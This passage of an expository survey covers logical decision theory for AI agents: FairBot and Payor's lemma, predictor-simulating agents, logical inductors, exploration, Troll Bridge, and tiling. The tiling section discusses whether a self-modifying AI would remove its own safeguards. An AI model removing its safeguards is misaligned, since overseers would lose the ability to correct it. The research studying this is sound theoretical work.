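4. PA has now proved □x → x, so it also proves □(□x → x).
5. By the assumption again, PA proves x.

This proof uses neither the third fact about the box nor a sentence that refers to itself, both of which are needed to prove Löb's theorem. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for a proof of cooperation that first proves Löb's theorem.

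The lemma applies directly to groups. Let E be "all three programs cooperate", and let □E mean that the theories of all three prove E. Each program cooperates if its own theory proves □E → E. If all three theories prove □E → E, then all three programs cooperate. This is the lemma's assumption with E in place of x, so the lemma implies that all three cooperate. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, also by Critch, interprets □E → E as a statement of trustworthiness, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will. Each member cooperates once it has verified that the group is trustworthy in this sense.

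A reader objected that these programs would also cooperate if they proved that no proof of E exists, because □E → E would then have a false premise. The reply was that, by Gödel's theorem, a consistent theory can't prove any sentence unprovable. One commenter wanted agents to cooperate because they see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it, and thought the older method, which relies on a self-fulfilling proof, was a poor model of that. Critch was still working on a version for limited proof lengths and had only roughly stated the result he expected.

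For two players, the corresponding program A cooperates exactly when PA proves "if PA proves that A cooperates, then B cooperates". *Is there only one FairBot?* observes that this program is FairBot, although it looks like a new design.

1. If PA proves that B cooperates, it proves every conditional with that conclusion, so A cooperates.
2. Now suppose that A cooperates. It does so because PA proved something, which PA can verify, so PA proves that A cooperates.
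3. PA can verify that proof too. Together with the conditional, this yields a proof that B cooperates.
4. A therefore cooperates exactly when PA proves that B does.

Slepnev's earlier program, which looked for a proof that both players return the same value, is also equivalent to FairBot. Payor's lemma therefore simplifies the proof without changing the behaviour. The post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) measures the simplification by counting the levels of possible worlds each proof requires, and finds two for Payor's method and four for Löb's.

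However, not every unexploitable program that cooperates with itself is FairBot. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* described a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this program, because it requires a proof in PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+1 could prove this about the program only by proving its own consistency.

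The Kripke-frame post also proposes a replacement for PrudentBot's test against DefectBot. The new program cooperates if its opponent would cooperate supposing PA proves the program cooperates, and would defect supposing PA proves the program defects. This seems closer to what a prudent player wants to know, but an apparently fatal problem was found later. In the chain of worlds, every sentence is provable at world 0, so FairBot cooperates there even supposing PA proves its opponent defects. World 0 is visible from every higher world, so the new program's test fails and it defects against FairBot.

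### The agent that simulates its predictor

Extra computing power normally helps an agent, but Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which it seems to do harm. The agent can run the predictor's whole program, while the predictor is too weak to run the agent and can only reason about it in general terms. The agent works out what is in the opaque box, treats the contents as settled, and takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty. An agent that always took only the opaque box would get $1,000,000.

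*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* models this problem and a similar one with a good outcome. In both, the agent searches for proofs as modal UDT does, starting with the best payoff, $1,001,000. The predictor fills the box only if it can prove that the agent takes one box. One player uses PA and the other uses ZFC, which can prove that PA is sound.

| Agent searches | Predictor searches | The agent takes | The agent gets |
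|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to length N | all PA proofs | one box | 1,000,000 |
| all PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N | both boxes | 1,000 |

When the agent uses ZFC and N is large enough, it succeeds:

1. Its search is finite, so PA can prove what it returns by following the computation step by step.
2. ZFC proves this, and also proves that PA is sound. It therefore has a short proof that the agent takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does.
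3. It follows that if the agent takes one box, the predictor fills the box, and the agent gets 1,000,000 dollars.
4. If ZFC is sound, it has no proof that any action yields 1,001,000, so the agent acts on the proof in step 3 and takes one box.

When the players exchange theories, the agent loses:

1. The predictor's search is now finite, so PA proves what the predictor does.
2. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000, and the agent takes both.
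3. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both yields 1,000 and doesn't prove that any action yields more, so the agent again takes both.
4. ZFC can carry out this reasoning in a short proof. The predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty.

The chicken rule doesn't help because the agent never proves that it won't take an action. Its mistake comes from knowing the predictor's output, which makes "if I take one box, I get nothing" a theorem. A commenter noted that the agent's theory can't prove the predictor's theory consistent, so taking both boxes is arguably right. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that taking one box yields 0 and doesn't prove that it yields 1,000,000. If PA had proved both, one could at least dismiss them as spurious.

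### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to limit the agent's proof search so that the agent can't work out the prediction. The successful agent above has such a limit, but its theory also implies that the predictor's proofs can be trusted. Without that assurance, an agent with a short search can't rule out that the predictor will prove something false, so it can't prove that taking one box fills the box. The limit must be too low for simulating the predictor but high enough for the argument that links the prediction to the action, so whoever sets it has to analyse the predictor first. A low limit may also stop the agent from solving unrelated problems that need long proofs.

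Slepnev's agents could perhaps discover the right limit on proof length for themselves, but they couldn't act on it, because they rank actions by their proved utility and have no rule for ranking the proofs themselves. Suppose an agent proves that any decision based on a proof longer than N symbols yields at most 1,000 dollars. It would then do well to ignore longer proofs, including any it has already found.

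A more ambitious remedy is to choose a policy before reasoning further. In Counterfactual Mugging, an updateless agent keeps to the policy that looked best before it saw how the coin landed. An agent could likewise keep to its policy after making mathematical discoveries. A comment on *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* describes a "logically updateless" agent, which commits to a policy early in "logical time" when this raises its expected utility. Logical time is roughly the order in which an agent settles mathematical facts. The agent would first adopt the policy "take one box, whatever I later prove about its contents", and only then simulate the predictor. The predictor can easily verify the policy, so it fills the box.

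Nobody has specified how early the agent should choose. If it chooses too late, it already knows that the box is empty, but if it chooses too early, it may not yet have worked out that the predictor is reliable, or even what the payoffs are. To compare policies whose results it hasn't proved, the agent also needs estimates of those results, which a search for proofs doesn't provide. When two agents use the method, each may benefit from committing before the other has finished thinking, so both may commit while they still know very little.

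The post itself questions how much such problems should count in judging a decision theory, on the grounds that a real predictor is unlikely to be equally accurate about every algorithm. Even someone who knows an agent's code perfectly is unlikely to know exactly what the agent has observed.

GlobalUDT is a function, separate from the agent, that takes descriptions of an environment and any agent in it and returns the best strategy available to that agent. It searches for proofs the same way Soares and Fallenstein's procedure does, so it produces the same bad recommendation for a program that always returns Low.

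GlobalUDT works for a proof-based agent only if the theory it uses can't predict the agent. If GlobalUDT uses ZFC to advise an agent that searches for proofs in PA, it may prove what the agent does and then give bad advice about everything else. Using PA instead avoids this problem, but doesn't help an agent that simulates its predictor. PA still proves that the box is empty, so GlobalUDT also recommends taking both boxes.

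The constant program example also leaves unclear what the function should suppose. A table of payoffs might use the program's output as the label for the lowest prize. To work out what would happen if the program returned High instead of Low, we could change the agent's output but keep the label, and the agent would get the highest prize. If we changed both, it would get the lowest. The description of the environment doesn't determine which counterfactual is right.

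### When several outcomes are provable

FairBot is written for a game in which both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. According to Barasz and colleagues, the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a problem of coordination or bargaining. Their theorems don't show how to solve that problem.

Suppose programs P and Q can share 10 dollars if they both name the same split, and otherwise get nothing. One split gives P 6 dollars and Q 4, and the other gives P 4 and Q 6. Each program goes through the two splits in some order and names the first one that PA proves the other program will name. If there is no such proof, it names none.

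If both programs start with the split that favours P, Löb's theorem makes that split provable, and both name it. If both start with the split that favours Q, they agree on that one instead. Now suppose each starts with the split that favours itself. The chain of worlds gives the result:

| World | P names | Q names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the split that favours P | the split that favours Q |
| 1 | the split that favours Q | the split that favours P |
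| 2 and above | none | none |

At world 0 every sentence is provable, so each program names its favourite split. At world 1, the only lower world is world 0, where the other program named its own favourite, so each accepts that split. From world 2 on, neither program has named the same split at every lower world, so neither names one. In reality both get nothing, although each would have accepted 4 dollars. The programmers could avoid this by agreeing on an order, but they would then have to bargain over the order. Small differences cause trouble even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Slepnev's oracle agent can give up against a copy that checks its actions in a different order.

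With three players, the programs may also form coalitions. Barasz and colleagues leave open how three programs would divide a prize that they receive only if a majority agrees on the split.

Duclaux and colleagues examine how a population might settle on one of several outcomes. They consider eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and the unconditional ones. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. The equilibria fall into three groups. The players always cooperate in the first group and always defect in the second. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which both players use the same mixture of programs, both cooperate with probability 11/18, and each gets 1.5 on average.

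They then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation, usually as a mixture of DupocBot and other programs that cooperate with it. This result depends on which programs they included and on an assumption about the outcomes of two matches, which nobody has settled. With the opposite assumption, 95.9 per cent of the populations reached full cooperation. Both players in this game also prefer the same one of the two symmetric outcomes, so the result doesn't show how programs would divide the 10 dollars.

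Full access to the other program's code is also a strong assumption, so Duclaux and colleagues give each program only a probability distribution over what its opponent might be. In their experiments, more information generally led to more cooperation, with exceptions in narrow ranges where the programs knew little. They also prove that if each player can always switch to a program that makes any move the player likes while looking the same to the opponent, the outcomes of equilibria without randomisation are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. For example, an opponent that only tests a program on sample inputs can't punish a change that affects only the real match.

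## Replacing proof with probability

An agent that acts only on proofs can't use a predictor that is right 99 times in 100, or a consequence that it strongly suspects but can't prove. To use them, it needs degrees of belief about logical facts, such as what U() returns. Dai's 2009 algorithm left the task of assigning these to its "mathematical intuition subroutine".

Ordinary probability theory doesn't work either, as *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) explains. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". Someone who doesn't know whether φ is true could find out by calculating. But if φ is true, so is "1 + 1 = 2 implies φ", and the laws of probability make a sentence at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

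An omniscient agent that knows its own code also knows which action it will take, so calculating the expected utility of any other action again means dividing by zero. If the agent has some doubt about its hardware, each of those actions has a defined expected utility, but *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows that this value may still be absurd. In its example, an agent almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, so it expects going right to come with insanity and other disasters. If the agent always goes left because of that expectation, its reasoning is flawed.

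### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat beliefs as prices. A share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of one half. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, set out the definitions briefly:

- A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each list gives finitely many sentences a price between 0 and 1.
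- A *deductive process* is a theorem prover that publishes a growing finite set of theorems.
- A *trader* is a rule that turns each day's prices into orders to buy and sell. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices.
- A trader *exploits* the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. On each day, "possible" covers every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems published so far.

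A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

Suppose the market keeps pricing sentences of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader sells one share, waits until the theorem prover settles that digit, and then sells another. If about a tenth of those digits are 7s, the trader gains 40 cents per share on average, and its profits grow without limit. It has to wait because if it had a thousand unsettled sales, the theorems proved so far might not rule out its owing a thousand dollars. A logical inductor's prices can't allow such a trader unlimited profits, so its prices for late digits approach 10 cents, unless some fast method predicts the digits better.

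Similar arguments yield the other guarantees. Every price converges, because otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If the theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. This applies to "PA is inconsistent", so a logical inductor based on PA gives that sentence a limiting price above 0. The prices also reflect patterns long before the proofs are found. If a program can't return both 0 and 1, the prices of the two results come to add up to at most 1 dollar, even while the program is too slow to run.

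A logical inductor can have beliefs about its own prices without running into the paradoxes of self-reference. One example is a sentence equivalent to "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If its price were clearly below 50 cents, the sentence would be true and therefore underpriced. If its price were clearly above 50 cents, it would be false and therefore overpriced. For a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the prices approach 50 cents.

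These guarantees concern the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the known bounds on how fast the prices improve are poor. They call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and note that the algorithm doesn't make decisions, not even about which questions to work on.

### From prices to decisions

An agent can still use the prices. If P is the current price list, the natural estimate for action a is

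Σ u × P(A = a and U = u) / P(A = a),

where the sum runs over the possible utilities u. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

The estimate is unreliable when the agent rarely takes the action. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the price of "A = 10" is 0.001, made up of 0.0004 for "A = 10 and U = 10" and 0.0006 for "A = 10 and U = 0". Taking 10 then has an estimated utility of 4, which is less than 5, so the agent takes 5. The error in the prices is less than a tenth of a cent, so a trader gains almost nothing by correcting it. As with a spurious proof, the low estimate keeps the agent from taking the 10, so experience doesn't correct the error either.

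The standard remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with small probability ε, so every action keeps a positive probability. Over many similar rounds, the agent sees what each action yields. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploratory rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones.

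Even unpredictable exploration shows only what happens when the agent departs from its usual policy. In one of their examples, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A single random theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or regards it as a freak event. An agent that adopted stealing as a policy because of that result wouldn't get the job. Exploration can also be disastrous, since an agent that tries every action will eventually press a button that destroys the world if one is available.

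### Ratifiable policies

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem about where learning by trial can end up when rewards may depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it acts, as well as on the action it takes. The agents in the paper estimate a value for each action from experience and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate.

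A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the environment is responding to that policy. The theorem covers agents whose estimates become accurate if their policy converges. If such an agent's policy does converge, it converges to a ratifiable one.

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has probability q of taking only the opaque box, and the predictor has the same probability of filling it. The opaque box holds 10 if it is filled, and the transparent box holds 5.

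- Taking one box is worth 10q.
- Taking both is worth 5 + 10q.
- The whole policy is worth q × 10q + (1 − q) × (5 + 10q) = 5 + 5q.

The best policy is to always take one box, which yields 10. But for every q, taking both boxes looks better by 5, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take both, which yields 5. An agent that usually takes one box learns from its exploratory rounds that taking both yields 15, so it moves away from the best policy.

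The result depends on what the predictor foresees. If it predicts each action, including exploratory ones, with a fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary learning problem, and the agent learns that one-boxing pays more if the predictor is accurate enough. Bell and colleagues consider a predictor that foresees only the action probabilities more realistic for programs, because a reader of the code can know the probabilities without knowing the random draw.

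Ratifiable policies can be good. In the puzzle Death in Damascus, Death has predicted whether the agent will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and waits in the predicted city. If the agent stays with probability d and survival is worth 10, staying is worth 10(1 − d) and fleeing is worth 10d. The only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which is also the best policy. An epsilon-exploring agent still can't settle on it because, except when exploring, it always takes whichever action currently looks better. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which a more gradual learner never converges.

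Without endless exploration, a policy only has to meet the weaker condition that all the actions it does take are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition. Less exploration therefore allows one-boxing, the best policy in Newcomb's problem, but it also allows always taking 5 dollars instead of 10.

### Troll Bridge

So far the damage has come from poor or misleading evidence. Troll Bridge is a problem in which an agent goes wrong by reasoning correctly from its own code. Demski's post *Troll Bridge* credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Under the bridge lives a troll who destroys it if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the first version means that the agent's logic is inconsistent:

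```
U():
    if A() == cross and PA is inconsistent: return -10
    if A() == cross: return 10
    return 0
```

The agent looks for all the utilities that PA proves for each action and takes the action with the highest utility. PA is consistent, so a program that simply crossed would get 10, but this agent stays. Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, then U is −10".

1. Suppose PA proves S, and suppose that the agent crosses anyway.
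2. PA proves from the code of U() that staying yields 0. The agent therefore crosses only if PA also proves that crossing yields 0 or 10.
3. PA then proves two different utilities for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross. By explosion, it also proves that crossing yields 10.
4. PA can verify that it has this last proof, and that such a proof makes the agent cross. It therefore proves that the agent crosses. Together with step 3, this makes PA inconsistent.
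5. The troll destroys the bridge, and U is −10.
6. PA can carry out steps 1 to 5, so it proves "if S is provable, then S". By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

The agent finds a proof that crossing yields −10 and a proof that staying yields 0, so it stays.

The chain of worlds from provability logic gives the same answer. The agent crosses at world 0 and stays at every higher world, so "the agent crosses" is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent". When modal UDT faces the five-and-ten problem, "the agent takes 5" has the same solution. That solution was harmless there, but here it leaves the agent 10 worse off. An agent that searches for proofs in PA+1 can prove that PA is consistent, so it crosses, but a troll that tests PA+1 will stop that agent as well.

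The troll bridge argument also has a probabilistic version. Degrees of belief might seem to avoid the problem, since an agent that thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the troll would destroy the bridge would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. In the probabilistic version, the agent assigns probability 1 to whatever its logic proves. If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses, and if it assigns probability 0 to staying, it stays. This is the chicken rule in terms of probability. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility and stays if there is a tie. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses because it assigned probability 0 to crossing.

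1. Suppose the agent's logic proves S, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. Unless crossing has probability zero, its expected utility is −10, which is worse than staying.
3. The agent must therefore have crossed because of the zero-probability rule, so the troll destroys the bridge.
4. This shows that if S is provable, then S is true, and by Löb's theorem S is provable.

The agent is now certain that crossing leads to destruction. It would refuse to cross even if destruction were only 0.000001 worse than not crossing, because it gives no weight to the outcome worth 10.

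A reader of *Troll Bridge* objected that an agent with sensible logical uncertainty would cross because the odds look good. Demski answered that such an agent still accepts a proof when it finds one, and this proof is short. Random exploration doesn't help either if the troll also counts exploring as a dumb reason to cross. The post states, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then find the argument and stop.

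One can weaken the chicken rule's trigger from a proof to a probability of zero, then to a probability below ε, and finally replace it with a random draw, which is exploration. Each variant keeps actions possible so that the agent can reason about them, but each also gives the troll something to punish. Dropping them all would bring back spurious proofs, which are a much more common problem than trolls.

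### Is refusing a mistake?

Some readers of the post thought the agent's reasoning was sane. One restated it as saying that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it has proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and the bridge blows up. Another argued that the agent is right about what kind of agent it is. It requires logical certainty, and it isn't at fault for being unable to get it. Defenders of proof-based decision theory have said in discussions that the agent does control whether PA is consistent, in which case the troll is merely unfair.

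Demski accepts that an agent that needs proofs can't be blamed for staying, since it can't prove that the bridge is safe. He objects to its certainty that the bridge would blow up. He compares the agent to a chess player who could force checkmate in four moves by sacrificing her queen. She reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, so if she did, she would bungle the next moves and miss the checkmate. After a long exchange, Demski conceded that it can be sensible to expect bad moves after a bad one. He still objected to circular reasoning in which a move looks bad only because bad moves would follow it, and bad moves would follow it only because it looks bad.

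A third reader proposed that the agent's conclusion is right for an observer but wrong for the agent. An observer who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but an agent that is still deciding should consider only what crossing would cause.

This seems the most accurate description of the dispute. S is a theorem about this agent, so the agent isn't believing anything false. But a program that crosses without thinking gets 10. The payoff in the first version depends only on the action taken and on a fact about PA that the agent doesn't influence, so refusing is a failure by the test of extensional problems. The probabilistic version is harder to judge this way, because the troll in that version does look at the reason for crossing. It counts against the agent that it refuses to cross regardless of the prior probability it assigns to the risk.

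*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) suggests a way to block the probabilistic argument. The agent would keep a separate expectation of what each action would lead to, instead of computing it from conditional probabilities. A proof of S would then leave the expectation for crossing at 10, so step 2 of the argument would fail and Löb's theorem could not be applied. The expectation for the action the agent actually takes must match what happens.

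That condition alone is too weak. For example, an agent facing Newcomb's problem with 1 dollar in the small box and 10 in the large one might believe that two boxes always pay 1 dollar more than one. If it takes one box as an experiment and receives 10 dollars, it will believe that two boxes would have paid 11, and nothing ever tests this belief. Demski also argues that a bookmaker can extract money from an agent whose separate expectations differ from its conditional probabilities. He therefore wants the two to agree in situations that really occur, but not by definition. One idea is to learn the expectations from conditional bets that the market refunds whenever the agent doesn't take the specified action. He had not constructed such a system.

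### Hypotheses that promise rewards

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids estimating the value of actions that the agent doesn't take. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for it, as if bidding in an auction for control of the decision. The winner pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Small regular allowances let every hypothesis win occasionally.

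The criterion has two parts. First, in the long run, the agent must not overestimate the rewards of its own choices on average. Second, if some efficiently computable hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must test it infinitely often and find that the actual rewards fall short of the predictions.

In a repeated five-and-ten problem, the hypothesis "take 10 and get 10" outbids "take 5 and get 5", and its prediction comes true. A proof that taking 10 yields nothing doesn't outweigh that record. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor foresees every actual choice, including tests, a prediction of 1,000,000 for taking one box comes true, but a prediction of 1,001,000 for taking two does not. Oesterheld and his co-authors prove that their agents learn to value lotteries at their expected reward, even when the lottery is a bet on a digit of π that is too hard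 to compute. They also prove a folk theorem for games between such agents, which says roughly that play can settle on any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone. The theory therefore allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it, and it covers only decisions that recur.

Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, address cases where agents predict each other in a single decision. A program can query the oracle about whether a program, including one that uses the oracle, returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below p, but may answer at random if it equals p. For example, a program might query whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than one half, then return 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Any fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle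 answers "yes" half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

With such an oracle, agents can predict one another without an infinite regress. If each maximises its expected utility and treats the others' moves as independent of its own, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing its move alone. Two copies of such an agent therefore defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The oracle makes the agents' predictions consistent but does not determine whether they should reason causally or evidentially.

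### Would the agent keep its own decision procedure?

A further test for an agent that can rewrite itself is whether it would want to. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a property *tiles* if an agent with that property isn't motivated to remove it from its later self. They want results about tiling partly to show when an AI system would keep its safeguards. Earlier work on agents that use proofs ran into Löb's theorem, because such an agent can't in general prove that whatever its successor proves is true. Agents that maximise expected utility don't face this obstacle in the same form.

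Their results, which they describe as sketches, concern Dai's two versions of updateless decision theory. UDT 1.0, the original, picks each response separately, and UDT 1.1 is the corrected version. The two can differ when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose somebody asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button, erases its memory in between, and tells it which time it is. Pressing green both times pays 10 dollars, pressing red both times pays 5, and a mixture pays nothing. UDT 1.1 presses green twice. UDT 1.0 presses red if it assigns a probability above two thirds to pressing red on the other occasion.

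| Version | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UDT 1.1 | policy fairness | it strictly prefers no self-modifying policy |
| UDT 1.0 | policy fairness, policy coordination | it strictly prefers no self-modifying action |
| UDT 1.0 | fine-grained fairness, limited self-modification, faith in joint argmax, action coordination, knowledge of decision procedure | it strictly prefers no self-modifying action |

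*Policy fairness* means that policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. For every policy that rewrites the agent, another policy behaves identically without rewriting it, so rewriting can't offer higher expected utility. The proof is short because UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy in one enormous calculation and never has to trust a later choice.

*Policy coordination* rules out traps like the buttons by requiring that, if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's separate responses also looks at least as good. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying too, because it comes close to assuming that the agent already believes its decisions are good.

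The last theorem makes the agent reason about its later choice without knowing what that choice will be. Its five assumptions are these:

- *Limited self-modification*: a self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response doesn't modify the agent again.
- *Fine-grained fairness*: forcing a later response is worth the same as only pretending to force it, on the supposition that the agent would have given that response anyway.
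- *Faith in joint argmax*: the agent expects at least as much from "whichever later response belongs to the best pair of responses" as from the best pair that it can name.
- *Action coordination*: the agent is certain that the later response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of decision procedure*: the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0.

Fairness implies that a self-modifying action is worth the same as some pair of ordinary responses, so it is worth no more than the best pair. The next two assumptions imply that the agent can get the value of the best pair by leaving the later choice to UDT 1.0, and the last implies that the agent knows it will do so.

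Demski and colleagues identify faith in joint argmax as a weak point. It resembles knowing exactly how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. The theorems also assume that every response has a well-defined expected utility. The chicken rule's purpose is to make such estimates possible, so the theorems don't answer Benson-Tilsen's question of whether an agent would keep it.

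A realistic version would replace the ideal prior with something like a logical inductor. Updatelessness then becomes a problem, because a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. The agent should use what it later works out unless it has a reason not to. Demski and colleagues illustrate both cases with a Counterfactual Mugging in which the agent pays 10 dollars on heads to earn 100 on tails. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor asks what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent should pay only if it now thinks the probability of heads is less than 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay.

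The agent can treat thinking in the same way only if it counts a change in its own prices as an observation. But a sentence that lists all of tomorrow's prices is far too long to have a price today. Eisenstat's unpublished "Bayesian logical induction" assigns probabilities to these long sentences so that, conditional on tomorrow's price list being Q, each sentence has the price that Q gives it. The change in prices from one day to the next is then an ordinary update on evidence. His conditions also allow a useless solution, in which the agent is certain that its prices will never change. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would yield a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 under logical uncertainty.

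### Agents that predict themselves

Levi thought that a deliberating agent should have no probabilities for its own acts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans and colleagues, 2025) bases its agents on such probabilities. In standard models, a learning agent predicts only its observations and treats its actions as inputs from outside. In this paper, the agent uses a single set of hypotheses to predict its actions and observations together, so it is uncertain about itself in the same way as about everything else.

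Such an agent treats each action it considers as evidence about which hypothesis is true. If it believes that another player may run a similar algorithm, its own cooperation is evidence that the other player will cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues show that this reasoning can lead to forms of cooperation that agents modelled as separate from their world can't reach. They also study ideal agents that start from a universal prior and can form consistent predictions of one another.

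The agent again forms its estimates by conditioning on an action. A universal prior gives some weight to every computable pattern of behaviour, so every available action starts with a probability above zero. But if the agent has almost never taken an action, it has little evidence about what would follow, and its estimate depends mostly on the prior.
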